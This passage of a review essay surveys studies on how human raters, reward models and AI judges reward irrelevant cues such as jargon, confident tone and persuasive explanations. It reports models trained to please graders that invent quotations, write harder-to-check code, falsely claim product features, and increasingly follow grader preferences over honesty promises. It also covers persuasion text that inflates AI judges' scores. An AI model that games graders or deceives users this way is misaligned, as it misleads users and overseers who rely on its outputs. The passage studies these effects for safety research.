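Even rewarding a model only for correct answers can change its other behaviour. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a hint from the user. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90% across training runs. The Price equation closely predicted how training changed the model's tendency to follow wrong hints. By the same logic, a model rewarded only for correct answers could come to use more jargon if its correct answers happened to contain more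 of it than its wrong ones.

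## Tests of reward models, AI judges and trained language models

Irrelevant detail can spread as in the worked example only if raters favour it, a reward model or AI judge learns that preference, and training changes what the language model writes. Researchers have tested each step, but mostly with other cues, such as confidence, length and plausible reasons for wrong answers.

### Confident answers and human raters

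Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what people's overall ratings of AI answers capture in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 texts, such as summaries and how-to guides, and another group marked specific errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered a text's rating the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

The researchers then gave language models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language. Quality ratings correlated with ratings of assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). These correlations don't show that either trait raises ratings, because a good answer may also seem more assertive. The researchers got more informative evidence by checking a subset of the answers for factual errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed more of these errors in assertive answers. The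 researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the crowdworkers found more.

Complex language did not have this effect. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in answers generated with an instruction to use long words and technical terms as in the other answers. The study is therefore better evidence that raters trust a confident tone than that they trust technical vocabulary.

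### Reward models and jargon

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests whether reward models have the same preferences as people. The researchers took questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question with more jargon, and then rewrote the result in plain language. Each pair consists of these two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should be similar in both.

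The researchers made 100 such pairs for jargon and 100 for each of several other features. Three people judged each pair and the majority decided. For vagueness, the judges were three of the researchers, because the questions were about research on language processing. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference dataset, also scored the pairs.

| Feature | People chose the version with more of it | Reward models chose it |
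|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| List structure | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Vagueness | much less often than the models | about 61% |

The reward models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, whereas people strongly disliked it. The models also disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. Given how often the models and people each chose jargon, unrelated choices would disagree about 49% of the time, so the models' choices seem to have been no guide to which jargon people would accept.

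People disliked jargon when GPT-4o used it to replace plain words in full answers, turning "healthy blood pressure", for example, into "hemodynamic homeostasis". The same kind of replacement lowered satisfaction with complete explanations in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments. Jargon has helped most as part of an irrelevant fact added to a circular explanation. The researchers who used GPT-4o did not test this, so their result is not strong evidence against the seductive allure effect.

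The preference data may explain why the reward models penalised jargon so little. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, which is between the win rates of 53% and 57% in the worked example. In ordinary data, the answer with jargon may also be the better-informed one. The rewritten pairs largely removed that advantage, and people then rejected the jargon about four times out of five. A reward model that had learned to treat jargon as a sign of knowledge would still reward it. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it more directly by rebalancing the original data and training new reward models on it.

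They also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. The models' preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The models also chose the more flattering and agreeable answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

### Correcting the reward models

To correct the biases, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They trained the reward models further on these pairs, using 500 to 1,000 examples for each feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

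| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The correction worked best for jargon and vagueness, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. But in the added examples, the answer with the feature always lost, so the reward models learned to score answers with that feature lower everywhere. For list structure, which people like, this may have moved the reward models away from human preferences.

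The corrected reward models chose jargon less often, but there is little sign that they learned when a technical term is useful. Even if their choices had been unrelated to people's, choosing jargon less often would have cut disagreement by about 15 of the 17 points. The researchers also did not train a language model with the corrected reward models, so they did not test whether its answers would contain less jargon or whether the bias would move to another feature, a possibility Lamparth's team warns about.

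### Adjusting public rankings for style

Chatbot Arena uses its visitors' votes to rank language models, so a model can rise in the ranking by writing in a style that voters like. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula behind the ranking:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(strength of A − strength of B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …)))

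Each z measures a difference in style between the two answers, and each c is the weight that best fits the votes. For length, z is based on the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. This ratio is only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words), but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The other features were counts of headings, bold text and lists, and length mattered more than any of them. When the formula included all four, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

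The site's operators later added emoji and emotional tone to their style adjustment, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a weight of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headings. They have continued to publish style-adjusted data for newer models, and added Gemini Flash 3.5 after a user pointed out that it was missing (andreferretti, *Text style control is out of sync*). Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another public ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

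None of the features named in these adjustments measures technical vocabulary or whether a technical statement explains anything. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the votes are observational and that longer answers may be better. If they are, an adjustment could take away credit that a model deserves. Adjustment also leaves the votes unchanged, so a developer who trains a reward model on them will still train it on voters' preferences about style.

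### Persuading AI judges

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested AI judges with sentences that have nothing to do with the quality of an answer. They had GPT-4o write deliberately incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and asked 14 language models to score them from 0 to 5. They then added persuasive text to the same solutions, such as an appeal to authority claiming that a mathematics expert had validated the solution.

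The team gives detailed results for four judges on six sets of problems, or 24 comparisons per technique. Stressing the effort behind the solution, and so inviting a fair reward, raised scores in 23 comparisons. Suggesting that the judge had approved similar work before raised them in 22, citing an authority in 18, and asking for pity in only seven. Pleas for pity also added text, so extra length alone is unlikely to explain the other results.

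The increases were small. The largest was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one set rose from 3.88 to 4.19. Appeals to consistency had the strongest effect, raising scores by an average of 3.55%, but this average excludes the comparisons in which they failed to raise scores. The scores before persuasion are more worrying, because one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, already gave the flawed solutions averages between 3.0 and 3.7.

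### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

Ordinary explanations can have a larger effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 AI judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to invent things. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with each answer.

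| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges accepted more right answers and more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Cai's team used signal detection theory to separate this willingness to accept answers from the ability to distinguish right from wrong ones. The function z converts a percentage into the matching point on a bell curve. The difference z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected) measures ability, and the average of the two z values measures strictness. Calculated from the average rates in the table, ability rises only from 0.54 to 0.61 with a plain justification, while strictness falls from −0.46 to −0.84. In its own judge-by-judge analysis, the team also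 found a clear fall in strictness and no clear change in ability.

Overall accuracy reflected little of this. It fell by less than two points, because accepting more right answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones.

More rhetorical explanations were not more misleading. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, and three language models rated how rhetorical each was on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings had zero correlation with how much the techniques reduced the rejection of wrong answers. Threats reduced rejection by 15.2 points, and an information-dense style reduced it by 14.4. The average ratings ranged only from about 1.8 to 3.0, so more extreme rhetoric might have a different effect.

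Two control conditions bear more closely on irrelevant detail. Text that looked like an explanation but contained nothing specific made the judges slightly stricter. Reasoning borrowed from another question in the same field made all 14 judges much stricter, although it had the right style and vocabulary. Technical-sounding text therefore did not make the judges more lenient when it obviously didn't fit the question. However, the frontal lobe sentence does fit its subject, and the researchers did not test statements that sound relevant but explain nothing.

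A visual cue added to the effect. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with one. They rejected only 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named, even though the box showed only where the object was, not whether it was the right one.

On the main set, the eight open-weight models rejected wrong answers less often when they saw explanations, by about 20 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected them slightly more often. Even on easier questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time by themselves, persuasive explanations reduced the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question first, helped on average, but how much these instructions helped varied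 between judges.

The harm from training with such a judge would depend on how developers use its verdicts. If every answer to a question comes with an equally plausible explanation, the bias favours them all about equally and mostly cancels out. If only some answers have explanations, or if answers only need to pass a fixed threshold, a language model could learn to justify wrong answers instead of correcting them.

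### Approval without correctness

In Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment, training raised human approval of the models' outputs but barely changed their correctness. The table also shows how often evaluators approved wrong outputs before and after training. The models had 7 billion parameters, and the team trained the model for the reading task once with a reward model built for that task and once with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes.

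| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators made the wrong decision 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Tight time limits probably contributed, although evaluators had the same limits when they judged the untrained models' work.

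Wen and colleagues found that the reading model had learned to support its answers with invented quotations and statistics, and to argue for wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their simple tests. They seem to have been more likely to approve the model's work because it was harder to inspect.

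### The dispute over the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the program cut them to fewer than 500 before passing them to the language model. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were trained without the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna's team repeated the original training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

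They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave the full passages to both that model and the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they kept Llama 3.1 but again left text out of the passages, it learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

In their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the original study's three set-ups and did not repeat its tests with human evaluators. They also found that the program had cut off about a third of the programming problems, and that a limit on output length might have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

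Wen's team replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they had deliberately hidden the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

That defence is partly convincing for lay readers of explanations, who often can't check what they are told. But the language model didn't have access to the relevant text either, and a developer would normally try to prevent that. The reading experiment is best taken as evidence about what happens when neither the model nor its grader has the information needed to answer, so training can improve only the argument. It is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people when they could learn to answer correctly.

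### Empty rhetoric after training

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied models trained for immediate user satisfaction. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech made without regard for the truth. In one test, a language model acts as a shopping assistant for a user who can see only the products' prices and has to ask about their features.

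Training raised satisfaction, with more than 80% of responses receiving the top rating, but it also made the assistant less honest. When Llama-3-8b was given no information on whether a product had the feature the user wanted, it claimed that the product did 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the information showed that the feature was missing, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

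To test whether the model had become confused, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and measured its beliefs by the probabilities of its answers. They then calculated a score of 1 minus the absolute correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims, so a score of 1 means the two are uncorrelated. The score rose by 0.285 after training. The trained model still had information about what was true, but its claims depended less on that information.

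The researchers also counted four kinds of misleading language on three sets of prompts. The table gives the increases they reported after training.

| Kind of language | Shopping | Varied assistant roles | Political topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Vague qualifiers | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| True but misleading statements | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unsupported claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

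Empty rhetoric, which Liang and colleagues define as fluent text without substance, is the closest of these to irrelevant technical detail. It became more common after training, but had no clear effect on whether users made poor purchases, either before or after. True but misleading statements did much more harm, and the estimated harm per statement nearly doubled after training.

An AI judge did the counting, and the categories are hard to apply. When people labelled the same kinds of language, their agreement was only 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority of people 70–90% of the time, but the majority label is a weak standard when people agree so little. The false claims about products are better evidence, because the researchers knew what information the assistant had. The effects were much larger in the shopping test than elsewhere, and the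 shopping scenarios and the trained models came from the same earlier project, so training may have taught the models a way of selling more than a general way of talking.

### Models that follow the grader's preferences

A language model might also use a cue because it has information about what its grader likes, without having been rewarded for that cue. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

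The researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then received a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A model that ignores the grader should not break the promise more often after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task.

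A version from early in training broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions also tended to follow the grader more on trivial matters of style, such as whether to use double quotation marks, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations.

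The result about style suggests another way irrelevant detail could spread. A model that had learned from its training texts that lay readers like neuroscience in explanations might add some whenever it expected a lay grader. It might leave the neuroscience out for a neuroscientist, so an expert's check could miss the habit. This is speculation, because Højmark's team did not study explanations and the grader in their documents was automated.

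### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a language model on lay readers' approval and then measured how much irrelevant technical detail it added to its explanations. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* measures jargon, but only at the reward-model stage. Wen's and Liang's teams studied trained language models but measured other tactics.

Researchers could fill this gap with existing methods. They could ask lay readers and specialists to choose between explanations, train one reward model on each group's choices, and use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model. Other specialists would mark the technical statements that did not contribute to the explanation, without knowing which copy had written it. Readers would rate their satisfaction and their belief in the claim, then take a test of their understanding.

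The questions should include some that the language model can answer correctly and some that it can't. The gap-filling account predicts that the copy trained on lay approval will add most of its irrelevant detail where it can't supply the real cause.
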